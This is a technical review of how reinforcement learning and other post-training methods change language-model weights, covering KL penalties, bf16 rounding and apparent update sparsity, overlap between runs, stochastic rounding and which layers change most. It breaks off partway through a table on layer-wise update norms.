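Mukherjee and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct using GRPO with and without a KL penalty. The share of weights that stayed the same to within 0.00001 was 69.8% with the penalty and 68.8% without it. It is unclear whether the penalty was the only difference between the runs. The researchers introduce the experiment as a test of both the KL penalty and gradient clipping, and say they compared models "with and without these regularization terms", but they describe the two results only as with and without KL. If they removed both, the difference of one percentage point is their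 combined effect.

The share of changed weights rose from 30.2% with the penalty to 31.2% without it. If that share grows in proportion to the distance, as it roughly should for small updates, the model without the penalty moved about 3% farther. The difference may be real, since two DPO runs in the same paper with different random seeds both left 63.3% of weights unchanged. But the penalty could have shortened the larger movements considerably without affecting the share of weights that changed. One pair of runs also can't show what a much larger β would do.

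A comparison of released models is broader but looser. KTO, a relative of DPO that learns from answers marked good or bad, uses a reference model, while the preference methods SimPO and ORPO do not. The table uses the same test for unchanged weights.

| Method | Reference model in the loss or reward | Model | Unchanged weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Yes | DeepSeekMath-7B | 68.5% |
| PPO | Yes | Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B | 80.8% |
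| KTO | Yes | Llama-3-8B, from an SFT checkpoint | 81.2% |
| KTO | Yes | Eurus-7B | 96.0% |
| PRIME | No KL penalty | Eurus-2-7B | 77.0% |
| ORPO | No | Two Mistral-7B models | 53.2% and 76.9% |
| SimPO | No | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 76.4% |
| SimPO | No | Llama-3-8B, from an SFT checkpoint | 86.5% |
| SimPO | No | Two Mistral-7B models | 89.1% and 91.4% |

The main table in Mukherjee and colleagues' paper lists 86.5% of weights as unchanged after SimPO on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Their appendix lists 76.4% for that model and 86.5% for the one that started from an SFT checkpoint, so the main table probably has the wrong row. Either figure supports their point that training without a reference model can leave most weights unchanged.

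The closest comparison is between two Llama models trained from the same SFT checkpoint, one with SimPO, which uses no reference model, and one with KTO, which uses one. SimPO left slightly more of the weights unchanged. This suggests that other training choices matter at least as much as using a reference model. It doesn't show that a reference model makes the weights move more, because the methods also have different losses and possibly different learning rates.

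Zhu and colleagues left the KL penalty out of their own experiments in *The Path Not Taken* because they thought it could obscure how reinforcement learning changes the weights. They used DAPO, a variant of GRPO, at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶. Their run from Qwen3-8B-Base left 79.7% of the stored values unchanged. A GRPO model trained from the same base left 79.9% unchanged, but its developers may not have used a penalty either.

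### What happens when β varies

Several researchers have trained the same model with different values of β, but they report accuracy or output drift instead of weight distance. In *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning*, a larger β in GRPO substantially reduced the KL divergence from the reference model. A smaller β produced larger gradients, but under Adam, larger gradients don't necessarily move the weights farther. Accuracy was best at intermediate β values of 0.0075 and 0.01.

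The KL penalty's effect on performance varies. In *Where to Look* (2026), a model had to move through a scene until it reached a target viewpoint. It succeeded 24.8% of the time after SFT, 15.0% after GRPO with β = 0.05, and 9.4% after GRPO with β = 0.01. With the weaker penalty, the model lost more of what it had learned. *AGPO* (2026) tests much smaller values of β with another variant of GRPO on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Raising β from 0 to 0.001 lowered accuracy on MATH from 77.2% to 76.3%.

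At the other end of the range, *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) describes a theorem-proving model trained with β = 0.1. The stronger penalty stopped GRPO from reducing the model's chance of finding a proof when given many attempts, but it also left the model little better than the base model. We would expect this if the penalty kept the outputs close to the reference model's. In any of these runs, the weights could still have moved far in flat directions, where the outputs barely change.

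Many developers of recent models have dropped the penalty. Lambert lists GLM-5 and the Kimi models from K2 to K3 as examples. In the TMax project, which trained agents to use a computer's command line, Lambert and colleagues found that a small penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so they set β to zero. β can't explain how far the weights of such models move, though the learning rate and number of steps still limit the distance.

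### Equal norms, different outputs

Sehanobish and Lovering's GRPO experiments show how loosely weight distance and output change can be related. They used LoRA, froze the matrix A and trained only a small subset of the entries in B, usually 10,000 or 50,000. They chose these entries at random in some runs and by large average gradients or large squared gradients in others. The runs on Qwen models had no KL penalty.

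B starts at zero, so its final value equals its total change. The researchers plotted its norm, multiplied by LoRA's scaling factor, against the change in the model's predictions on 100 mathematics problems. The norm of B is a reasonable proxy for the norm of the full update BA, because A's rows are random, nearly perpendicular, and about the same length.

Random and selected subsets reached similar norms, but only the selected ones changed the predictions much. The table gives the KL divergence between the original model and each final model.

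| Model | Random entries | Large squared gradients | Large average gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.004 | 0.283 | 0.324 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.012 | 0.240 | 0.339 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.008 | 0.154 | 0.145 |

The selected entries produced 18 to 81 times as much divergence as the random ones. If the norms were equal, the Fisher approximation implies that the average curvature along the updates differed by the same factor. This fits the accuracy results on MATH-500, where random entries raised Qwen2.5-1.5B from 17.4% to 18.8% and selected entries raised it to 42% or 44%.

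Since β was zero, a penalty can't have caused the difference between the subsets. But the results suggest that a penalty would act strongly on the selected entries and hardly at all on the random ones, although both had moved about as far. The researchers measured KL on the text of the problems rather than on the models' answers, and used only the 25 most likely tokens at each position, so the exact values would differ from those in a training run.

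Ordinary LoRA training, which can change every entry, also changed the predictions less per unit of norm than training only the selected entries did, so much of its change to the weights had relatively little effect on the predictions.

### Staying close without a penalty

Reinforcement learning may keep the outputs near the starting model's even when β is zero. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) argues that policy gradient methods, such as PPO and GRPO, favor the solution with the smallest KL divergence from the starting model among those that earn the full reward.

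Suppose a model gives correct answer A with probability 0.4, correct answer B with probability 0.1 and a wrong answer with probability 0.5. Discarding the wrong answers leaves A with 0.8 and B with 0.2. The KL divergence from the original model is then log 2 ≈ 0.69, the smallest possible for a model that is always right. Always answering A would give 0.92. SFT on examples that all contain B would lead the model to always answer B, which is equally accurate but gives a divergence of 2.30, over three times the minimum.

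The proof turns this into a repeated procedure. The first step finds the closest distribution that contains only correct answers, and the second fits the model to that distribution as well as it can. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that repeating these steps leads to the fully correct model with the smallest KL from the start, under these assumptions:

- There are finitely many possible answers, each with a reward of 0 or 1.
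- The model gives one answer per prompt, with no sequence of interactions.
- The possible models form an exponential family, in which log-probabilities are linear in the parameters apart from a normalizing term, and every answer has a nonzero probability.
- At least one model in the family always answers correctly.
- Each fit is exact, or the errors over all the fits add up to a finite total.

The researchers acknowledge that neural networks don't generally form an exponential family, so training may not reach the closest solution. The theorem also requires a nearly complete fit, where ordinary training takes only a small gradient step. In a simple model with one adjustable score per answer, the gradient raises each correct answer's score in proportion to its current probability. A's score would initially rise four times as fast as B's, so the ratio of their probabilities would climb above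 the original 4 to 1. The KL would end up above 0.69 but no higher than 0.92, its value if the model always answered A. The theorem's exact conclusion fails here, but the model still ends up much closer to the original than if it had learned to answer only B.

For large models, the experiments provide better evidence than the theorem. Shenfeld and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with SFT and with GRPO. They tried overlapping ranges of learning rates and set GRPO's KL coefficient to zero. On science questions, GRPO reached the same accuracy as SFT with much less KL divergence. A simpler on-policy method that learned only from the model's correct answers behaved like GRPO, which supports the role of on-policy data discussed above.

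SimPO moved the outputs about as far as SFT did in this experiment, yet most weights in the released SimPO models did not change. Although the models and data were different, this is another reason not to infer how far the weights moved from how far the outputs moved, or the reverse.

### From small KL to small weight changes

Zhu and colleagues try to connect the two distances mathematically. They first bound how much one update can change the outputs. Their target distribution is proportional to q exp(R/β), where q is a reference model and R the reward. If the update fits the model to this target and the change is small enough, then

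KL(π_new ‖ π_old) ≤ (1 + o(1)) KL(target ‖ π_old),

where o(1) is an error that vanishes as the target approaches the old model. In other words, the outputs move by no more than about the distance to the target. The target isn't always close, however. If the model solves a problem only 1% of the time and β is small, the target is almost always correct and its divergence from the old model is about log 100 ≈ 4.6.

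The target above is undefined when β is zero, so Zhu and colleagues rely on clipping the ratio between new and old token probabilities. If the ratio stays between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, the KL per token is at most −log(1 − ε), or 0.223 for the common choice ε = 0.2. For an answer of 1,000 tokens, that allows a KL of 223, which is too large to be a useful limit. Their analysis gives a much tighter bound, of order ε², when the steps are small. But clipping in PPO and GRPO doesn't strictly keep the ratio in this range, because it only removes a token's reward gradient once the ratio has moved too far in the rewarded direction. Updates for other tokens can still push the ratio farther.

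Zhu and colleagues then convert the bound on outputs into one on weights. If an update has a KL of at most K and the curvature is at least μ in every direction it uses, then approximately

‖Δθ‖ ≤ √(2K/μ).

In the two-parameter example, K = 0.5 and μ = 0.01 give a limit of 10, the length of the longest update in that table. If the curvature has no positive lower limit, a small KL does not limit the distance. Transformers have completely flat directions, such as the rescaling of normalization weights described earlier, so the limit can hold only for updates that avoid them. Zhu and colleagues say that measuring curvature directly in large reasoning models would take too much computation, which leaves the limit without a numerical value.

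It is safer to infer a minimum weight change from a given KL. If the largest curvature of the KL with respect to the weights is λ, a small update that produces a KL of K must have a length of at least about √(2K/λ). A weaker penalty that lets the outputs move farther therefore raises the minimum distance the weights move, but the actual distance may be many times that minimum.

Even a valid limit on each step only loosely limits the change over a whole run. For small changes, KL grows with the square of the distance, so 1,000 steps with a KL of 0.000001 each would produce a total KL of about 0.001 if their directions were unrelated and about 1 if they all went in the same direction. The one-step result also doesn't distinguish reinforcement learning from SFT, since any method changes the outputs only slightly when its steps are small enough.

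Adam's step size limits weight movement more directly than the KL penalty does. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, an ordinary step changes the weights by at most about 0.005% of their norm, regardless of the curvature or the KL coefficient β.

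## Does reinforcement learning leave most weights unchanged?

Reinforcement learning often leaves most weights exactly as they were in the 16-bit files that developers publish, while supervised fine-tuning (SFT) rarely does. But a typical 16-bit weight can't store a change much smaller than 0.3% of its value, and many of the changes from reinforcement learning are smaller than that. When the training program keeps its weights in 32 bits, nearly all of them can change.

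### The original claim

Mukherjee and colleagues examined ten models and seven algorithms. They counted a weight as unchanged if it moved by no more than 0.00001. By that measure, reinforcement learning and preference tuning left 68.5% to 96.0% of the weights unchanged, compared with 6% to 15% for supervised fine-tuning.

The share of weights left unchanged was lowest for DeepSeekMath-7B, trained with GRPO, and highest for Eurus-7B, trained with KTO. DPO left 95.2% of the weights unchanged in the 70-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model. GRPO left 86.0% unchanged in DeepSeek-R1-Zero, even though that model trained for more than 8,000 steps.

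The researchers concluded that reinforcement learning trains a small subnetwork and leaves the rest unchanged. Across 21 checkpoints saved during one run of PRIME, about 72% of the weights never changed, 8% changed and then returned to their starting values, and 20% ended up different. The researchers attribute the small share of changed weights mainly to training on text close to what the model would write itself, but the number format is a simpler explanation.

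### How bf16 hides small changes

A bf16 number has one bit for its sign, eight for its exponent and seven for its fraction. The exponent selects a range between two neighbouring powers of 2, and the fraction divides that range into 128 equal steps. The number 0.02 lies between 1/64 and 1/32, or 0.015625 and 0.03125, so the gap between stored values there is

0.015625 / 128 ≈ 0.000122.

The closest stored value to 0.02 is about 0.020020, and the next one up is about 0.020142. If training adds 0.00004 to the weight, the result rounds back to 0.020020, but if it adds 0.00007, the result rounds up to 0.020142, a recorded change of 0.000122. The stored value changes only if the weight moves by at least half the gap between adjacent stored values, about 0.000061.

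The gap shrinks for smaller weights. This table shows how many steps of 0.000001 in the same direction it takes to change a stored weight.

| Weight | Gap between stored values | Movement needed | Steps needed | Does a one-gap change exceed 0.00001? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.000122 | 0.000061 | 62 | Yes |
| 0.002 | 0.0000153 | 0.0000076 | 8 | Yes |
| 0.001 | 0.0000076 | 0.0000038 | 4 | No |
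| 0.0001 | 0.00000048 | 0.00000024 | 1 | No |

The effect of the small changes depends on how the program stores the weights during training. Most reinforcement learning programs keep a 32-bit master copy of the weights, add every update to it, and run the model on a copy rounded to bf16. Small changes accumulate in the master copy, so the bf16 weight in the first row of the table jumps at step 62.

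Pure bf16 training keeps no higher-precision master copy of the weights. The program adds each update directly to the bf16 weight, and if the update is too small, the weight rounds back to its old value. Even a million updates of 0.000001 would leave a weight of 0.02 unchanged.

Pure bf16 training can make any method's weight updates look sparse. In Altaf's first fine-tuning runs, which stored the weights in bf16 and used no reinforcement learning, 77% to 98% of the weights never changed. With 32-bit weights, no more than about 0.001% stayed the same.

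Losing updates to rounding can also hurt performance. Singh (2026), in *Full-Weight VLA Fine-Tuning Without an fp32 Master Copy Silently Erases Most Updates*, studied robot-control models trained mostly on demonstrations. Without an fp32 master copy, rounding erased at least 79% of the updates to bf16 weights at every step checked. At a low learning rate, adding the copy raised one model's success rate from 5.1% to 80.9%. At the default learning rate, where more updates were large enough to survive rounding, it raised success from 89.0% to 97.7%.

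Developers can partly compensate with a higher learning rate. *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) finds that SFT and DPO need larger rates when they update bf16 weights directly. When a published checkpoint has many unchanged weights, the cause may therefore be the storage format used during training as much as the training method.

### Correcting the test for unchanged weights

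The fixed limit of 0.00001 adds another error. Below about 0.002, the gap between neighbouring bf16 values is smaller than the limit, so a weight can move to the next stored value and still count as unchanged. Zhu and colleagues give the example of a weight that doubles from 0.000001 to 0.000002. It moves through about 134 bf16 values, but the test counts the weight as unchanged.

They say that a fixed limit can either overstate or understate how many weights stayed the same. But with two bf16 files it can only overstate the number, because identical stored values differ by zero, so they always count as unchanged.

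Mukherjee and colleagues show how much the limit matters by repeating the count in their paper's appendix with the limit set to 0.00000001, which is close to requiring exact equality.

| Training | Model | Unchanged, limit 0.00001 | Unchanged, limit 0.00000001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Tulu 3 8B | 81.4% | 76.0% |
| DPO | Tulu 3 70B | 95.2% | 87.6% |
| GRPO | DeepSeekMath-7B | 68.5% | 68.1% |
| PPO | Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B | 80.8% | 52.5% |
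| KTO | Eurus-7B | 96.0% | 71.8% |
| PRIME | Eurus-2-7B | 77.0% | 75.3% |
| SimPO | Mistral-7B, from an SFT checkpoint | 91.4% | 62.6% |

The GRPO result hardly changes, but the KTO model's share of unchanged weights, the highest in the original claim, falls from 96.0% to 71.8%, below that of Tulu 3 8B. The share of weights that PPO changed rises from 19% to 48%.

Zhu and colleagues instead use a relative tolerance, counting two values as equal if they differ by no more than 0.1% of the larger one. Different bf16 values are always more than 0.39% apart, so only identical stored values count as equal. RLVR left 36% to 92% of weights unchanged, and SFT left 0.6% to 18.8% unchanged.

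The difference between methods therefore remains after the correction. It is clearest in Klear-Reasoner-8B, where SFT left 0.6% of the weights unchanged and the GRPO stage that followed left 69.5% unchanged. But reinforcement learning does not always leave most weights unchanged. In five models trained from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, the unchanged share ranged from 36.3% to 53.8%, and three of the five runs changed more than half of the weights.

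### What happens in a single step

Almost no bf16 weights change in a single training step. Miahi and Belilovsky compared the weights of five models before and after each of 400 GRPO steps and found that, on average, about 99% stayed the same in each model. *AuroraRL* (2026) reports that 1.12% of the weights in Qwen3-4B changed in one step, and that the share soon fell below 1% and stayed there for 800 steps.

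Miahi and Belilovsky found that about 99% of gradients were nonzero, so a lack of gradient doesn't explain why most weights stay unchanged. At their learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶, an ordinary Adam step is too small to change the stored value of a bf16 weight larger than about 0.0008 in magnitude, because the step covers less than half the gap to the next bf16 value. Between 95% and 98% of the weights in these models are larger than that. Mukherjee and colleagues describe the weights outside the subnetwork as untouched, but their checkpoints can show only that the stored values stayed the same.

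Different weights cross a rounding boundary at different steps, so the share of weights that have changed grows over a run. About 7% of the weights changed between one PRIME checkpoint and the next, compared with 23% over the whole run.

Reinforcement learning programs often train the model on some machines and generate its answers on others, so they have to keep sending new weights between them. Because only a small share of the bf16 values change at each step, Miahi and Belilovsky send only those values, which cuts the transfer for a 7-billion-parameter model from 14 gigabytes to about 140 megabytes. The receiving machines get exactly the same bf16 weights as they would from a full transfer. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026), which describes a similar system, notes that the underlying 32-bit update can still change nearly all the weights.

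Weights that look unchanged in bf16 may have changed in the 32-bit master copy, and many such changes together can greatly alter what the model does. Gao and Gao (2026), in *bf16 Rounding Silently Discards Most RL Policy Updates*, trained a model on logic puzzles at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶. After one step, the version that used the 32-bit weights solved 84% of a set of 64 puzzles, up from 17%. The version rounded to bf16 was still at 19% after three steps. In longer runs, they estimate that the bf16 version was 50 to 150 steps behind the 32-bit one.

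### Sparsity as a measure of distance

If rounding explains most of the unchanged weights, it should be possible to predict their number from the relative change. Suppose, as in the estimates for Zephyr above, that the weights and their movements both follow bell curves, and that large and small weights move equally far on average. If a stored weight changes once it has moved by about 0.28% of its value, the unchanged share is approximately

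(2/π) arctan(0.0028 / r),

where r is the relative change and the angle is in radians. Nothing in the formula depends on the training method.

| Training | Relative change | Predicted unchanged | Measured unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B, DPO | 0.004 | 39% | 39% |
| OLMo 2 1B, reinforcement learning | 0.003 | 48% | 52% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, base to instruct | 0.012 | 15% | 14% |
| Qwen3-8B, all post-training | 0.084 | 2% | 2% |
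| Nvidia's long run from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 0.005 | 33% | 38% |
| DeepScaleR, from the same start | 0.001 | 78% | 54% |

The first four rows use Altaf's measurements and fit very well. The last two combine distances from Qi and colleagues with counts from Zhu and colleagues. DeepScaleR fits poorly, even allowing for rounding. Its relative change could be anything from 0.0005 to 0.0015, which gives a prediction of 69% to 89%. One possible reason for the poor fit is that a few unusually large weights raise the starting model's norm and make the relative change look small.

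The formula also reproduces the contrast between SFT and reinforcement learning. It predicts that 3% of the weights stay the same at a relative change of 0.056, the median for SFT in released models, and that 61% do at 0.002, the median for the training that follows SFT. Sparsity is therefore mostly another sign that the weights moved less, and it adds little evidence that reinforcement learning works differently from SFT.

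Two findings support this explanation. When Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate in reinforcement learning, the sparsity largely disappeared. They also cite experiments by Shenfeld and colleagues in which using 32-bit weights mostly removed the sparsity but did not improve the model's performance.

Longer training, like a higher learning rate, lowers the share of weights left unchanged, but more slowly. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) tracked PPO runs on models with 1 billion and 4 billion parameters and found that the unchanged share fell as training continued. In the PRIME run, Mukherjee and colleagues saw the share level off at around 80% and took this as a sign that it was converging. But if the weights move at random, their distance from their starting values grows only with the square root of the number of steps. By the formula, a run that ends at 80% would have been at about 83% two-thirds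 of the way through, so the curve would look nearly flat while the weights were still moving.

DeepSeek-R1-Zero trained for a long time, yet 86.0% of its weights were unchanged by the 0.00001 test. Because the training was so long, it is harder to explain this result by saying that the model moved only a short distance. Its relative change would help settle whether it did, but the studies discussed here don't report one.

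### Do different runs change the same weights?

Zhu and colleagues accept that rounding makes updates look sparse, but argue that rounding only reveals a real bias in where reinforcement learning changes a model. Their main evidence is that separate runs change many of the same weights.

One study compared five models trained from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B with different data and algorithms. It measured the Jaccard overlap for each pair, which is the number of weights that both runs changed divided by the number that at least one run changed. The average overlap for the query matrix in the 13th block was 0.58, compared with 0.43 for changes at random positions. The shared changes also formed stripes, along rows in the query, key and value matrices and along columns in the output matrix.

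Mukherjee and colleagues found a similar pattern when they repeated a DPO run with a different random seed. The second run changed 60.5% of the weights that the first had changed, compared with the 36.7% expected if the changed positions were random.

Random positions are the wrong baseline if rounding matters, because every run from the same checkpoint starts with the same small weights, and small weights cross a rounding boundary more easily. We can estimate the overlap this would produce using the same bell curves as before. Assume that the movements in the two runs are completely unrelated. If one run changes a share p of the weights and the other a share q, both will change a share of

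p + q − 1 + (2/π) arcsin[cos(πp/2) cos(πq/2)].

For p = q = 0.5, this gives 0.33 instead of the 0.25 expected for random positions.

| Difference between the runs | Measure | Random positions | Rounding alone | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | Share of first run's changes repeated in second | 36.7% | 63% | 60.5% |
| Training data | Share of first run's changes repeated in second | 14.6% | 33% | 26.7% |
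| Seed, data and algorithm | Share of first run's changes repeated in second | 23.0% | 75% | 59.1% |
| Data and algorithm, query matrix | Jaccard overlap | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.58 |

In the first three rows, rounding alone would produce more overlap than Mukherjee and colleagues measured. Their limit of 0.00001 probably reduced the measured figures, since it excludes many changes to the smallest weights, which are the most likely to change in both runs. In the last row, rounding accounts for about four-fifths of the overlap beyond chance. Results are similar for the other six matrix types that Zhu and colleagues list for this block.

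There could still be a real bias, but it would be small. The remaining gap might instead come from the simplifying assumptions, since real weights include more very small and very large values than a bell curve does.

The stripes might have the same cause. If the weights in some rows are smaller than average, those rows will change more often in every run. Comparing the stripes with the average weight size in each row would test this.

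Zhu and colleagues offer three more pieces of evidence for a bias, but rounding could explain each of them:

- **Which weights change.** Reinforcement learning changed small weights more often than chance would predict. It changed "principal weights" less often. These are the positions with the largest values after a low-rank approximation of the matrix, so they tend to hold large weights, which need larger movements to change in bf16.
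- **Rotated layers.** The researchers rotated or reordered parts of two layers in Qwen3-4B-Base without changing what the model computes. The overlap with an ordinary run then fell to chance in those layers and stayed high elsewhere. They take this as strong evidence that the pretrained model's geometry causes the bias. But the rotation also changes which positions hold small weights, so rounding predicts the same result.
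- **Training only principal weights.** Training just the principal half of the weights gave an average score of 53.8% on four mathematics tests, compared with 55.4% for the other half and 57.4% for all the weights. The outputs also moved away from the starting model more slowly. Large weights rarely change in bf16, so a model that trains only those weights would learn more slowly for that reason alone.

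The researchers reply that precision can't be the whole explanation, because their software accumulates the updates in 32 bits. A 32-bit master copy keeps small updates from being lost, but it doesn't guarantee that they will add up to half the gap between adjacent bfloat16 values. After 1,000 random steps at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, a weight has typically moved about 0.00003, and a weight of 0.02 has to move about twice that far before its bfloat16 value changes.

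Comparing the 32-bit master copies would be a much better test, because rounding to bf16 doesn't affect them. If several runs moved the same weights unusually far in those copies, the bias would be real.

### Training only some of the weights

Mukherjee and colleagues also tested whether training only the weights that change is enough to match full training. They trained a model, noted which weights had changed, then repeated the training from the same starting point with all the other weights frozen. The restricted model did slightly better. With DPO, it averaged 41.9% over five tests, compared with 40.3% for full training. With PRIME, it solved 72.2% of the MATH500 problems, compared with 69.8%.

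The two versions also ended up with similar weights, agreeing to within 0.00001 on 94.0% of them for DPO and 90.5% for PRIME. Most of this agreement comes from the frozen weights, which barely changed in the full run. If these runs changed about as many weights as the released Tulu 3 8B and PRIME models, the two versions agreed on only about 60% to 70% of the unfrozen weights.

The researchers add that all the weights agreed to within 0.0001 and describe the models as nearly identical. This is a weak test for such small updates. For weights of about 0.02, a relative change of 0.2% means that a typical weight moves by only 0.00004, so most of the starting weights would also pass.

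The experiment shows that training can succeed without changing the frozen weights, but it didn't test whether the chosen weights work better than a random set of the same size. In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, training a random 74% of the weights for 320 steps gave an average score of 55.3%, only 0.9 points lower than training their recommended selection of the same size.

*What Should We Freeze?* (2026) tests the preference for small weights using stochastic rounding, which lets small updates change large weights too. The model retained more with its large weights frozen than with full fine-tuning. But freezing the same number of random weights gave results that were not clearly different, with differences of +0.009 ± 0.018 in one setup and −0.017 ± 0.014 in another.

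Training far fewer weights can work if researchers choose them well. Zhang, Mukherjee and Peng (2026), in *Understanding LLM Parameter Update Sparsity through the Lens of Fisher*, measured how strongly each weight in Qwen3-1.7B-Base affected the probabilities of the model's own answers, then used a variant of GRPO to train only the weights with the strongest effect. Training the top 0.1% of weights achieved 85% of full training's improvement on MATH-500, and training the top 5% achieved 99%. Random selections of the same size did substantially worse.

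This is better evidence that a small set of weights can be enough, because the researchers chose the weights before training and included random controls. They go further and propose that low sensitivity explains why updates are sparse. If Fᵢ is the sensitivity of weight i, its diagonal entry in the Fisher information matrix, they prove that the expected gradient gᵢ satisfies

|gᵢ| ≤ √E[a²] × √Fᵢ,

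where a depends on the training method. In reinforcement learning, a is an answer's reward minus the average reward for that prompt. A weight that hardly affects the answers must therefore have a small expected gradient.

With Adam, though, a small gradient doesn't imply a small weight change. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their result covers expected gradients at one moment, and that accumulated weight changes also depend on noise, the optimizer and the learning rate. Their explanation would apply more directly to plain gradient descent.

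### Stochastic rounding

Stochastic rounding can keep weights in bf16 without holding back small changes. If a weight has moved 10% of the way to the next bf16 value, it rounds up 10% of the time. A single rounded weight may be off by nearly the full gap between bf16 values, but many roundings average out to the 32-bit value.

Nazemi and colleagues showed that bf16 with stochastic rounding learns as fast as FP16. To test the role of precision, they also simulated bf16 with one, two and three extra fraction bits. Each extra bit sped up training, and three were enough to match FP16.

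Gao and Gao compared ordinary rounding with stochastic rounding and a related method in 25 matched pairs of reinforcement learning runs. The new methods scored more than one percentage point higher in 18 pairs, within one point in six and lower in one, with an average gain of 6.1 points. On one type of logic puzzle, training with ordinary rounding reached 57% accuracy and then collapsed to 33%. Four runs with the new method ended at 57% on average, although one of them also collapsed late in training.

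The model has to use the same stochastically rounded weights to generate answers and to calculate gradients. When Gao and Gao used them only to generate answers, several runs collapsed, some to zero accuracy. Nazemi and colleagues also found that using stochastic rounding only to generate answers left the reward well below FP16's.

Stochastic rounding also affects how many weights appear unchanged. A weight that has moved 10% of the way to the next representable value would always look unchanged after ordinary rounding, but would look changed in about one in ten checkpoints after stochastic rounding. Two checkpoints could therefore have very different sparsity even if training had moved their 32-bit weights by the same amount.

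## Which layers and matrices change most?

Post-training usually changes every layer, and the most-changed layer often moves only about twice as far as the least-changed one. The main exception is the normalization weights, whose stored values often hardly change. The ranking of layers and matrices depends on the training data and on whether researchers divide each change by the size of the starting weights.

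### Why absolute and relative change can disagree

Suppose that training moves every weight in three matrices by the same distance, 0.0002.

| Matrix | Number of weights | Typical weight | Norm of update | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 million | 0.02 | 0.2 | 1% |
| B | 4 million | 0.02 | 0.4 | 1% |
| C | 1 million | 0.01 | 0.2 | 2% |

Every weight moved the same distance. Matrix B has the largest update norm because it has the most weights, and matrix C has the largest relative change because its weights started out smaller.

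Adam moves all weights by roughly the same amount when gradients are noisy. A ranking of layers or matrices is therefore only interesting if it differs from the ranking that equal movement would produce.

### Early, middle or late layers?

Zhao and colleagues found that the last layers changed most. They fine-tuned OLMo 2 and Mistral models and measured the norm of the update to the four attention matrices in each layer. In OLMo 2 13B, the norm was about 0.05 in the early layers, began to rise after the midpoint and passed 0.10 in the final layer.

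These changes are very small. Each layer of this model has about 105 million attention weights, so if a typical weight is 0.02, the starting norm is about 205 and the relative changes are only 0.02% to 0.05%. The SFT stage of the released OLMo 2 7B moved its weights by 7.3%, and the profile could look different after that much training. The profile of relative changes could also be flatter if the later layers have larger weights. For example, if the final layer's weights were twice as large as the early layers', the relative change would be about the same in both.

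Zhao and colleagues suggest that the training signal is strongest near the output and weakens as it travels back through the layers. Under Adam, though, a weaker signal doesn't by itself make updates smaller. Early layers might still move less if their gradients were less consistent from batch to batch.

The layers that changed most were not the best ones to train. When Zhao and colleagues confined LoRA to one of the middle fifths of OLMo 2 7B's layers, the model solved 37.5% of grade-school mathematics problems, compared with 28% when LoRA covered every layer. OLMo 2 1B solved 13.5% with LoRA in the last fifth and 19% with LoRA in every layer. In OLMo 2 13B, they trained one tenth of the layers at a time and tested the model on ToxiGen, which measures how well it recognizes toxic text. Accuracy was highest, at 47.7%, for the fifth of the ten groups and fell to 38.2% for the last. They also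 swapped trained layers into the base model. The middle layers again did best, but the effects on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, were only 0.1 to 0.3 percentage points.

Relative changes are more even across depth. The table gives Wang's figures for the layers that changed least and most between each base model and its instruct version.

| Model | Least-changed layer | Most-changed layer |
|---|---|---|
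| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 0.004 | 0.01 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.12 | 0.17 |

Rounding makes the spread between layers hard to judge in the models that changed least, because a range of 0.01 to 0.02 could mean that the layers were nearly equal or that one moved five times as far as another. The Llama models have more informative ranges, which are narrow. In Llama-3.2-1B, the first and last layers changed most.

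Gemma-2-2B has a wider range, but Wang's results conflict on which of its layers changed most. In a plot of relative change, the middle layers peak at about 0.06 and the late layers fall to 0.022, below the table's minimum of 0.04. The cosines, however, move away from 1 almost steadily with depth, which implies that the later layers moved farther. On average they fall short of 1 by 0.00071 in the first 12 layers and 0.00113 in the last 14. By the approximation cos ≈ 1 − r²/2, these gaps correspond to relative changes of about 0.038 and 0.048.

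Wang tested whether layers with larger gradients change more in the same model, using cosines to measure change. Wang computed the base model's gradients on 12 short pieces of text and code, and divided each layer's gradient norm by its weight norm. The correlation between this ratio and the cosine gap was −0.12, essentially zero, and depth was a much better predictor. We would expect gradient size to matter little under Adam. However, the gradients were largest in the middle layers, and relative change also peaks near the middle, so the test might have come out differently if Wang had used relative change instead of cosines. The texts were also not the ones Google trained on.

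Claims that fine-tuning mostly affects late layers are often about the vectors passing through the model, not the weights. *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning* (2026) measures how much these vectors change at seven depths in 15 models. The change grew toward the output in 189 of 190 standard training runs. But each layer's vectors carry the effects of all the layers before it, so this could happen even if every layer's weights moved equally far. Zhao and colleagues found a strong correlation (−0.79) in OLMo 2 13B between weight change and the cosine similarity of the vectors, but this is weak evidence of a direct link because both quantities vary with depth.

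### The training data can reverse the depth profile

Tang and Yang provide the best evidence about what determines how update size varies across layers, because they changed what a model learned while keeping the model, LoRA setup and learning rate the same. The table gives the average update norm per layer in Qwen3-4B, which has 36 layers. For the facts and the skill, the ranges cover both losses and both sources of text. For the runs in which the teacher was a copy of the student, they cover two sets of prompts.

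| Layers | New facts | New skill | Nothing to learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 8 | 0.24–0.33 | 0.25–0.29 | 0.04–0.05 |
| 9 to 17 | 0.25–0.39 | 0.26–0.27 | 0.05 |
| 18 to 26 | 0.33–0.46 | 0.18–0.25 | 0.05 |
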